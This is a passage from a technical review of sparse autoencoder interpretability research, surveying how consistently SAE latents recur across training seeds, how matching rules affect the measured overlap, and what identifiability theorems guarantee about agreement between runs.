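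The paper also models absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, A might have separate latents for animals and dogs, while B's animal latent doesn't fire on dogs and its dog latent writes both the animal and dog directions. In the idealised model, the plan assigns to B's dog latent exactly the share of energy from A's animal latent that falls on dogs. This holds only if there is no penalty and no other latents compete for the same weight.

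A pair of latents from the trained TinyStories-1M SAEs corresponds only partially. Both fire most strongly on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan assigns 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the weight of the second, which carries 1.8 times as large a share of its SAE's energy. Calling the pair "shared" would hide this asymmetry. A large fraction doesn't always indicate a close match, because the plan has to assign all the weight somewhere and the alternatives may have been worse.

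The penalty can also blur the fractions. When we compare an SAE with itself, all of each latent's weight should be assigned to that same latent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the share assigned this way was 99.8% for TinyStories-1M, 73% to 81% for GPT-2 small and TinyStories-33M, and only 28% to 29% for Pythia-160M. The fractions for individual Pythia latents are therefore mostly uninformative at that setting.

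On these three larger models, the paper compared SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents, using five seeds for each width. It ranked the latents by energy on separate texts and added up the costs of different groups. The strongest latents, which held half the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the total cost. There were only 2 to 16 of them, and they often fired on punctuation and function words. The weakest latents, which held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost. Weighting by energy therefore gives half the weight to a few strong latents, yet much of the measured disagreement still comes from weak ones. Some of the cost comes from the penalty, so these shares are more reliable for GPT-2 than for Pythia.

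Any measure based on firing also depends on the texts used. For the same TinyStories-1M SAEs, the cost between seeds was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. The paper found no clear difference of this kind in the larger models when it used ten seeds.

### Comparing the contexts in which latents fire

Activation similarity requires two latents to fire on the same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use transport differently, to compare the contexts of two individual latents. They collect the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly, take the model's activations at those tokens and weight each by how strongly the latent fires. The distance between two latents is the least movement of weight needed to turn one collection into the other. The two halves of the split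 percent-sign latent never fire together, but by this measure they would be close if the model's activations at percent signs are similar in financial and other texts.

Cao and colleagues designed the method for matching latents between layers, where decoder vectors belong to different spaces, and did not test it across seeds. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, a language model judged 68% of the method's matches similar, against 66% for matches by decoder cosine. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 59% and 20%. The language model compared descriptions based on the tokens that activate each latent, which favours a method that matches latents by those tokens. Replacing latents with their matches changed Gemma's loss by almost the same amount under both methods.

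A smaller test within one layer of Gemma is closer to comparing two seeds, because all the decoder vectors share a space. It used latents that respond to sums of two digits, such as those whose first number is 5. Volunteers who did not know which method produced each match ranked the matches from semantic transport well above those from decoder vectors. Comparing the contexts in which latents fire may therefore reveal fine distinctions that comparing their decoder vectors does not, even when the vectors share a space.

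### Does removing a match have the same effect?

The most direct test is to remove a latent, remove its match from another run and compare the results. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each and took their one-to-one matches by decoder vector in the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. To remove a latent, Li subtracted its contribution from every token and ran the remaining layers. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in output, summed over 500 held-out images, was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the sampled latent.

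| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average L0 | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Chance does not explain these passes. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder vectors stayed random, or when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches. The exact percentages depend on the limit. For DINOv2's layer 11, the share that passes is 61% with a limit of one tenth, 70% with a quarter and 75% with one half.

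In these settings, every passing pair had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, a condition close to the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. But 41% of the pairs that met this condition failed at layer 6 of DINOv2, as did 21% in SigLIP and 11% at layer 11 of DINOv2.

A short calculation shows why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. On one token, the two latents write $z_i a_i$ and $z'_j b_j$. The squared distance between these vectors, summed over tokens and divided by the squared size of the first, is

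$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. Even at the most favourable ratio, $r = c\rho$, this equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Keeping it at or below a quarter requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 at the layer itself, even if the latents fire identically. When Li fitted cutoffs to the results of a preliminary setting, the one for the decoder cosine came out at 0.96.

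The error at the layer predicts the result at the output well. A rule based on it gave the wrong answer for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the fitted cutoffs on the two cosines. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the rule takes about a hundredth of a second per pair, while running the later layers takes about a second. Li added the rule after seeing the first results, but it kept its advantage on new images and on a new sample of latents. Large disagreements between what latents write and what they do, like the one in the example with $u$ and $v$, therefore seem rare in these models. One pair did have an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, on images that Li had not used to find it. Layer 11 is also an easy case, because only one block of the model follows it. At layer 6, the rank correlation between the two errors was 0.86, compared with 0.98 in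 the other settings. Prediction may be harder in language models, where a latent can act through many later layers.

Splitting does not explain most of the failures. Li also replaced each latent with a sum of up to eight latents from the other SAE, chosen to reproduce what the original latent writes. At layer 11 of DINOv2, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,795, and a weighted sum of all of the other SAE's latents raised it to 1,852. If the second run had split the first run's latents into pieces, adding up the pieces should have made far more pairs pass.

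The failures are spread unevenly across latents. Some latents have counterparts with the same effect in run after run, while others rarely have one. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 8% of the sampled latents passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every latent had the same independent 12% chance of passing with each SAE, only about one in 5,000 would have passed with all four. The share was 33% in SigLIP, where equal chances would give 3%, and 58% at layer 11 of DINOv2, where they would give 24%.

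## How much of a dictionary recurs

The two most detailed studies of language models report different rates of recurrence. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of an SAE's latents had a counterpart in a second run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and found that a latent reappeared in a new run about 75% of the time. Each study kept the data and its order fixed across runs, so only the initial weights differed. The difference between their results must therefore come from the models, the SAEs and the matching rules.

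### Two runs on Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately and adds its output to the residual stream, the vector that runs through the model and collects each layer's contribution. The SAEs used TopK, had 32,768 latents each, and were trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on.

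Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder vectors to agree on the match, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. Most of the other 58% were paired with largely unrelated latents. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, they wrote that close to 60% of the learned features could therefore depend on the seed.

An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group both authors belong to, gives 53% instead of 42%. The model, the MLP, the width, the number of tokens and the threshold are the same as in the paper. The post doesn't mention the requirement that both matchings choose the same partner, but this cannot account for the difference of 11 percentage points, because according to the post the threshold already excludes more than 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree. A different $k$ or a different pair of runs could be responsible,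 but neither text explains the change. It seems safest to read the result for this set-up as "about half, or somewhat less".

The post also describes a third run, which reduced the share of the first SAE's latents without a counterpart in any other run from 47% to 35%. About a quarter of the latents missing from the second run therefore appeared in the third. If the third run also shared 53% of the first SAE's latents, then about 77% of those present in the second run were also present in the third. A latent that recurred in the second run would then be about three times as likely to recur in the third as one that did not.

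### What more runs add

For the paper, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, which gave them nine runs and 36 pairs to match. They formed every possible group of two to nine SAEs and, for each SAE in a group, counted the latents that had no counterpart in any other member. With all nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents still appeared in only one.

If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the eight other runs, only 1.3% ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all of them. The observed share is far higher, so some latents must be much less likely to recur than others.

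The shape of the curve contains more information. If latent $i$ has reappearance probability $p_i$, the expected share of latents with no counterpart in $m$ other runs is

$$U(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^m$$

If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, $U(m)$ would be $1/(m+1)$, which is 50% for one other run and 11% for eight. This power law falls towards zero as runs accumulate. Latents with $p_i = 0$ would add a constant that more runs would not reduce. Paulo and Belrose found that a power law with such a constant fitted their results significantly better than one without it, and concluded that some latents never have a counterpart when one trains a small number of SAEs.

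A latent that recurs in one run out of 50 has an 85% chance of being absent from eight other runs, so it is hard to distinguish from a latent that never recurs with only nine SAEs. The points on the curve also all come from the same nine SAEs, which makes the fit look more certain than it is. The levelling-off is good evidence for a large group of latents with very low reappearance probabilities, but not for a group that would stay unmatched after hundreds of runs.

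The results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to list a model's features by pooling runs. A ninth run still adds about 11,500 latents that the first eight lack. Across all nine dictionaries, about 103,000 of the 295,000 latents have no counterpart in any other dictionary.

### Other models, layers and positions

The lowest overlap in the paper came from its largest model, Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP, shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on SmolLM, a family of small language models, with a similar number of latents per dimension of the activation. These SAEs overlapped much more than the Llama ones, so the ratio of latents to dimensions does not determine the shared fraction. The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because the Llama SAEs also had more latents in total and were trained on a different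 model and different text.

Overlap also depends on where in the model the SAEs are trained. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, SAEs on MLP outputs overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream, but in Pythia they did not. In Pythia-160M, overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens of web text for each. They required a decoder cosine of only 0.7 or higher to match a latent with a counterpart in another run. They called a latent stable if its probability of reappearing was at least 0.95, and unstable if it was 0.05 or less.

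The mean of 0.75 describes few individual latents well. In this setting, 52.2% of the latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. If every latent had a 75% chance of recurring, the estimates from 95 comparisons would have a standard deviation of only 0.044, and practically none would reach either cutoff. This SAE therefore has a core of latents that nearly always recur and a smaller group that almost never do, which two runs alone could not have shown.

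About 38% of the latents lie between the two cutoffs, and the overall mean of 0.75 implies that these recur between 59% and 67% of the time on average. Some only just miss the upper cutoff. Among latents with good automatic explanations, 1,053 had reappearance probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 6,547 at 0.95 or above. "Stable" and "unstable" therefore describe the two ends of the distribution, and although most latents lie near those ends, the two labels don't cover the whole dictionary.

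Given the shares of stable and unstable latents and the overall mean, the formula for $U(m)$ implies that between about 6% and 20% of the GPT-2 latents would be missing from eight other runs. The corresponding figure for the sixth MLP in the nine Pythia runs was 35%. In both studies some latents hardly ever recur, but they make up a considerably larger share in Pythia.

The matching rule and the site probably explain much of this difference. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of a version of Pythia-160M, a set-up close to Paulo and Belrose's. At the three layers they tried, 53% to 57% of the latents were stable and 8% to 11% were unstable. The stable latents alone mean that two runs share at least half of their latents, compared with 42% in the sixth MLP. The amount of training cannot explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose used eight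 times as many tokens and found that longer training increases overlap. The remaining possible explanations are the encoder condition, the site and perhaps $k$, which nobody has varied separately here.

Stability varied widely across the other settings. At a width of 16,384, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, which fits the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose saw in early layers. In each of nine combinations of layer and width in Google's Gemma-2 2B, at most 4.2% of latents were unstable and 48% to 68% were stable. The worst result was at layer 7 of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents, where 46.8% were unstable and 31.6% stable. An SAE of the same width at layer 4 of that model had only 4.9% unstable latents, so the result looks more like a problem with that setting than a general effect of width. Many dead latents could produce such a jump, but the paper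 does not identify the cause.

Small differences between such figures mean little. For layer 7 of GPT-2 at a width of 16,384, the paper reports 52.2% stable latents in its comparison of SAE types but 44.7% in its comparison of models. Whatever caused this difference could easily also cause a gap of a few percentage points between two models or layers.

### The early reports of high overlap

Before these studies, the evidence seemed to favour agreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose cite two papers as finding that more than 90% of latents recur across seeds in GPT-2. They attribute the difference from their own results to those papers' use of narrower SAEs and of ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. This explanation fits one of the papers better than the other.

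The figure comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They mainly studied how dictionaries change with width, and compared seeds at a fixed width as a baseline. For SAEs with 3,072 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, 94% of latents had a nearest neighbour in the other run with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. These SAEs were less than a tenth as wide as the main SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, and they used ReLU with an L1 penalty, so both parts of the explanation apply.

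The matching rule was also more lenient, because it ignored the encoder and allowed several latents to share a partner. That probably doesn't explain most of the 94%. Leask and colleagues compared decoder similarity with activation similarity for two of their SAEs, which had 768 and 1,536 latents. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity explained 87% of the variance in activation similarity. At least in these narrow SAEs, latents with similar decoder directions also tend to activate on the same inputs.

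The same project is one source of the customary 0.7 threshold. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask added the larger SAE's 1,536 latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. A latent that supplies new information should reduce the reconstruction error, while one that duplicates an existing latent should increase it.

- Of the 657 latents with a highest cosine of at most 0.7, 628 reduced the error.
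- Of the 879 latents above 0.7, 598 increased it.

Bussmann and Leask call the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. It did not separate the two groups cleanly, since nearly a third of the latents in the second group still improved the reconstruction. When Leask and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2 2B, the threshold was near 0.4, so a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its nearest neighbour would count as a duplicate there but as new in the earlier model. If the right threshold for comparing seeds also varies by model, a fixed threshold of 0.7 could understate agreement in some models.

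Width doesn't explain the result in the other paper, by Braun and colleagues. Their SAEs started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 stayed alive, so they were not meaningfully narrower than the SAEs with 32,768 latents that shared 42%. In the text, they give no percentage but report that standard SAEs from different seeds learned similar latents, based on the distribution of maximum cosine similarities. The claim of "over 90%" therefore rests mainly on Leask and colleagues, while Braun and colleagues provide qualitative evidence that a wide ReLU SAE can be consistent too. Gerasimov and colleagues provide further support, having found that 81% of the latents in their most stable ReLU SAE at a width of 16,384 were stable.

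But ReLU with an L1 penalty does not guarantee that runs agree. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs end to end. This method replaces the model's activation with the SAE's output and trains the SAE to leave the model's final predictions unchanged, rather than to reconstruct the activation. These SAEs used the same ReLU and kind of penalty, but their latents differed greatly between seeds. Apparently, many different dictionaries can preserve the predictions equally well. When Braun and colleagues also required the model's activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the runs became similar again.

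High overlap does not require an L1 penalty either. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares two seeds for SAEs with fixed values of $k$, in a collection labelled "gemini". With 512 latents, 91.8% matched across seeds, about the same share as Leask and colleagues found with ReLU. With 32,768 latents and a larger $k$, only 54.5% matched. The paper also counts "persistent" latents, which have matches in all the wider dictionaries it considers. At each width, the persistent share was almost the same for both seeds, even at 32,768 latents (48.5% and 48.8%), where many individual latents did not match across seeds.

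### When only a minority is shared

The table lists the results in order of width. A dash means that the text of the study gives no $k$ for that SAE.

| Study | Model and site | Width | $k$ or mean L0 | Matching rule | Runs | Latents with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | "gemini" | 512 | 32 | Maximum matching by direction | 2 | 91.8% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 8 | 3,072 | 42 (ReLU) | Nearest decoder vector above 0.7 | Pairs | 94% |
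| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | "gemini" | 4,096 | 32 | Maximum matching by direction | 2 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | 64 | Nearest decoder vector at 0.7 or above | 96 | 75% on average |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | "gemini" | 32,768 | 64 | Maximum matching by direction | 2 | 54.5% |
| EleutherAI | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | – | One-to-one, encoder and decoder above 0.7 | 2 | 53% |
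| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | – | Strict rule | 2 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | – | Strict rule | 9 | About 65% in at least one of the other eight |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | 131,000 | – | Strict rule | 2 | 30% |

The shares fall almost steadily as width increases, but the rows differ in so many other ways that the table alone cannot show that width is the cause. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of models, quadrupling the width at layer 7 of GPT-2 lowered the stable share only from 44.7% to 43.2%.

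Two runs share only a minority of their latents in two rows of the table, Pythia's sixth MLP and Llama 3 8B. Both rows involve wide TopK SAEs on MLP outputs and apply the strict rule. Runs share at least half of their latents for the GPT-2 SAEs in the table and in most of the settings that Gerasimov and colleagues tried in Gemma-2 2B, where the stable latents alone make up more than half of the dictionary. Gemma-2 2B is more than ten times the size of Pythia-160M, so the low figure for Llama is not good evidence that SAEs for larger models agree less.

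Whether most latents recur also depends on the number of runs compared. For SAEs trained on Pythia's sixth MLP, a given second run contains 42% of the first run's latents, but about 65% appear in at least one of eight other runs. A latent that is missing from one other run may therefore still appear in another.

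## When theory says two runs must agree

Two runs can learn different dictionaries when many fit the model's activations equally well, but if only one fits, disagreement means that at least one run failed to find it. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it up to the order and scale of its latents. An identifiable dictionary may not match the features the model uses. But as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE whose runs disagree cannot be recovering those features reliably.

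### The spark condition

Sparsity makes up for having more latents than dimensions only if no activation has two different sparse descriptions. Let $D$ be the matrix of decoder vectors and $z$ a code, meaning the list of values that the latents take. A code is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its values are nonzero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if

$$D z = D z' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'$$

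For example, take four latents with decoder vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and let $k = 2$. The activation $(3,3)$ equals $3\cdot(1,0) + 3\cdot(0,1)$ and also equals $(2,1) + (1,2)$. Both descriptions use two latents, so the condition fails.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its decoder vectors that are linearly dependent. The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has at most $2k$ nonzero values, so the condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the example has a spark of 3, but the condition requires at least 5.

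*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that researchers use substitute conditions because computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition if $2k$ is no larger than the dimension. With 768 dimensions, that allows any $k$ up to 384. But a trained dictionary is not arbitrary, and it fails the condition if two latents have the same decoder vector, which reduces the spark to 2.

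### The uniqueness theorem

The theorem behind most claims that SAEs should agree comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose that every activation is a combination of at most $k$ vectors from a dictionary of width $n$ that satisfies the spark condition. There is then a set of

$$N = k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

codes with the following property. If the data include the activations for all these codes, any other dictionary of width $n$ that reconstructs the data perfectly with $k$-sparse codes is the same dictionary, up to order and scale.

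The proof matches sets of latents across dictionaries before it matches single latents. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose which $k$ latents are active, and the data contain $k\binom{n}{k}$ activations for each choice. A second dictionary also has only $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of $k$ latents, so at least $k$ of the activations from each set in the first dictionary must share a set in the second. If any $k$ activations from the same set in the first dictionary are linearly independent, the two sets span the same $k$-dimensional subspace. Once every set is matched, the intersections of the subspaces determine the individual directions.

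Song and colleagues adapted the theorem to SAEs and required both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition. The original theorem requires this only of the dictionary that generated the data, so if one run met all the conditions, every other run with the same width and $k$ and perfect reconstruction would have to agree with it.

Song and colleagues' first experiment used a width of 16 and $k = 3$. There are 560 ways to choose 3 latents from 16, so the theorem's count is $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ activations. They used 50,000, about a nineteenth of that, and TopK still recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly. This is possible because the count is sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer prove that four random activations from each set of latents, 2,240 in total, are enough with probability one. Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the count for specially designed data to 17,936.

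### From the theorem to a trained SAE

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the theorem's conditions. TopK makes the codes exactly $k$-sparse, and the loss pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. The spark condition follows from what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result gives the same code back. Two codes with the same reconstruction would break this property, because the encoder can return only one of them. With enough varied data, the theorem then applies.

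The proof of the round-trip property assumes that reconstruction is perfect and that every possible $k$-sparse code occurs for some training activation. No finite dataset contains every code. More fundamentally, an ordinary SAE, with a linear encoder followed by TopK, cannot have the property for all codes once $k$ is at least 2. Suppose latents $i$ and $j$ are active with values $s$ and $t$. For the encoder to return exactly $s$ for latent $i$, whatever $t$ is, latent $i$'s encoder vector must be at right angles to latent $j$'s decoder vector. If this holds for every pair, the encoder and decoder matrices multiply to the identity, which is impossible when there are more latents than dimensions.

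This undermines the argument for the spark condition, but the condition may still hold, since almost every dictionary satisfies it. The other premises are more doubtful for real SAEs.

TopK can force the codes to be sparse even when the activations are not sparse combinations of $n$ directions. Nobody knows the right $n$ or $k$ for a language model, and the number of features present probably varies from token to token. Song and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong $k$ on artificial data with 40 features, 8 of them active at a time. Recovery was best at $k = 8$ and fell sharply below it but gently above it, so they recommend erring slightly on the high side. The theorem can't explain this peak, because the activations had only 8 dimensions, so the spark was at most 9, far below the 17 required for $k = 8$. On Pythia-160M they tried values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and got the best agreement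 at 20, the lowest value tested, so it is unclear where the peak lies or whether there is one.

Reconstruction is also far from perfect. Nelson and colleagues scaled Pythia-160M's activations to length one and trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$, which had a mean squared error of 0.166. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the uniqueness theorem to noisy data and show that the dictionary's error grows in proportion to the noise, but only if the noise is small enough.

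Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 20$ on 500 million tokens, far too few to cover its roughly $10^{66}$ possible sets of active latents. In practice, an SAE can recover a dictionary without that coverage. Choi and colleagues generated a million artificial activations from 3,072 features, with about 60 active at a time. The data covered almost none of the possible sets, but a TopK SAE still recovered the dictionary with a mean cosine similarity of 0.98.

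Finally, the theorem applies only to dictionaries that already reconstruct perfectly. It doesn't imply that gradient descent will find one, and it doesn't cover two runs that stop at different local optima.

### Agreement when the true features are known

Researchers can separate these problems with artificial data, because they choose the true dictionary and can compare each run with it as well as with other runs. Song and colleagues made both comparisons using the mean absolute cosine under one-to-one matching. The table gives their results for TopK SAEs with the correct $k$.

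| | True features | Width | $k$ | Similarity to true dictionary | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched width | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | About the same |
| Surplus width | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too little width | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

At matched width, a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty reached a similarity of 0.63 to the true dictionary. This is hardly better than chance. By a rough calculation, two sets of 16 random directions in the 8-dimensional activation space would score about 0.6 when matched one-to-one.

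The sparsity rule may not account for the whole gap between 0.97 and 0.63. The features' values were Gaussian, so half of them were negative. A ReLU latent cannot take a negative value, so a standard SAE would need two latents for each feature, twice as many as it had. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps negative values. If the TopK encoder in the experiment did too, the comparison favoured TopK.

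With surplus width, each run finds nearly all the true features but agrees less well with other runs. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, meaning that several latents can represent the same feature about equally well and each run ends up with a different selection. Suppose there are two orthogonal true features and four latents. One run learns three copies of the first feature and one of the second, and another run does the reverse. Both runs contain the full true dictionary, so their similarity to it is 1. But one-to-one matching has to pair two copies of the first feature with two copies of the second, so the similarity between the runs is only 0.5, whereas nearest-neighbour matching would give 1.

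There is some direct evidence for such copies: in an SAE with 160 latents for 40 features, similarity to the true dictionary remained high well past the 40th-best latent. Averaging also explains part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77, because 0.95 covers only the 80 latents matched to true features, while 0.77 covers all 160. If 80 of the pairs between runs averaged 0.95 and the other 80 averaged 0.59, the overall mean would be 0.77.

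A version of Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem for dictionaries that are too wide guarantees that some of the true directions reappear, but fewer as the surplus grows. For any $k$ above 1, the guarantee ends before the dictionary reaches twice the true width. Song and colleagues' surplus SAE is exactly twice the true width, so its recovery of 0.95 is better than the theorem guarantees.

An SAE with too little width must omit or merge features, and runs can do this differently. When some features are rarer than others, the rare ones are affected most. Chance matches also inflate the scores in this setting. In a closely related set of runs with 20-dimensional activations, the SAEs scored 0.742 against the true dictionary and 0.621 against each other, but 80 random directions matched to 800 others in 20 dimensions would score about 0.67. Grouping the features into 100 clusters, so that only features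 from the same cluster occurred together, raised agreement between runs to 0.665 without improving recovery.

A matched width is not enough in larger problems. Choi and colleagues gave their SAEs as many latents as there were true features, in 768 dimensions with about 60 features active:

| True features | Similarity to true dictionary, TopK | Similarity to true dictionary, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
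| 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.970 |
| 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.777 |
| 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.367 |

With 12,288 features, TopK is close to chance. This failure must come from the SAEs and their training. The spark condition can't be the cause, since the true directions were random and $2k$ was only about 120. The data weren't the cause either, because a method that replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in every setting.

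The encoder causes part of the problem. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary of a 3,072-feature TopK SAE fixed and optimised each code individually, the codes' correlation with the true values rose from 0.862 to 0.947. With 9,216 features, the same step had no effect because the dictionary was wrong. This is the strongest evidence that two runs can disagree even when the data determine a single answer.

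### A theorem about instability

Nelson and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion from Song and colleagues. They write that they "show theoretically that SAEs are highly unstable", and that different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. Their impossibility theorem is much narrower. It states that, for at least one dictionary, every encoder with $k$-sparse codes has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

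The dictionary in the proof is a larger version of the example with $(3,3)$. All its decoder vectors lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace, and two different sets of $k$ decoder vectors each span it. An encoder can use the latents from either set without changing the reconstruction. Any $k+1$ of the decoder vectors are linearly dependent, so the dictionary violates the spark condition for every $k$ in the theorem.

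The two theorems are compatible because Song and colleagues assume the spark condition, while Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary that breaks it. The impossibility theorem holds the dictionary fixed and shows that the codes can differ. It doesn't show that training produces different dictionaries, or that training ever produces a dictionary like the constructed one, which could reconstruct only activations close to a $k$-dimensional subspace. The rival encoder can be any continuous function and may use negative values, so it has more freedom than an ordinary TopK encoder.

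Experiments provide the evidence that codes are unstable in practice. For two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the mean similarity of matched decoder vectors was 0.813. But on a given token, only 39.8% of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. With $k = 40$, this means roughly 23 of each SAE's 40 active latents had their match active in the other.

The same paper contains a positive theorem, which provides the theory behind the authors' modified SAE, called iSAE. It replaces the spark condition with a stronger requirement that researchers can estimate on real data. Take the latents active on either of two inputs. For any code $z$ that uses only these latents,

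$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

If $\delta$ is 0, these latents are all at right angles to one another. A small $\delta$ rules out both exact and near failures of the spark condition, but only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. Checking every possible combination is infeasible.

The theorem also requires varied data. For each latent, there must be two inputs that share it and no other active latent. For each set of latents that are active together, their values must vary in all $k$ directions. Nelson and colleagues replaced their original version of the second requirement after finding it too weak while formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. If both SAEs meet these conditions and have a small enough error on every input, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same up to order and sign. The remaining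 differences shrink to zero as the error does.

The theorem applies only when the error is very small. Even in the best case, $\delta = 0$, the length of the error vector can be at most $\zeta / (24\sqrt{k})$, where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. For activations of length one, $\zeta$ is at most about 1, so with $k = 40$ the limit is 0.0066. The TopK SAE's mean squared error of 0.166 corresponds to an error of about 0.41, about sixty times the limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for SAEs like this one.

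The paper's experiments fit the theorem when the error is close to zero. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions, an SAE with a more powerful encoder had an error of 0.001, and the agreement between its dictionaries was 0.999. An ordinary TopK SAE had an error of 0.447 and an agreement of 0.606, partly because half of the features' values were negative and its latents could not represent them. On Pythia-160M, the SAE with the more powerful encoder again had the lowest error, 0.148, but its dictionaries agreed slightly less than those of the ordinary TopK SAE (0.797 against 0.813). A modest reduction in error does not bring two runs closer together when both are still far from perfect reconstruction.

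### What the best dictionary looks like

Even if training always found the optimum, the optimum might not contain the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simplified SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Because the second and third point in opposite directions, they largely cancel, and the optimal SAE assigns the three features the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

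Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is the unique optimum if the width equals the number of features, the features are so rare that two are almost never present at once, and no two feature directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The last condition limits the result severely, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, or 1,536 for a model with 768 dimensions. Many of the SAEs that researchers compare have ten or twenty times that many latents.

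Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, avoids assumptions about true features and asks what any optimal dictionary must look like under an L1 penalty, if each code is also optimal. For two latents with decoder vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, the condition is that

$$-\cos(d_1, d_2) \;\text{ lies within the range of }\; \frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2} \;\text{ on tokens where } z_1 = 0$$

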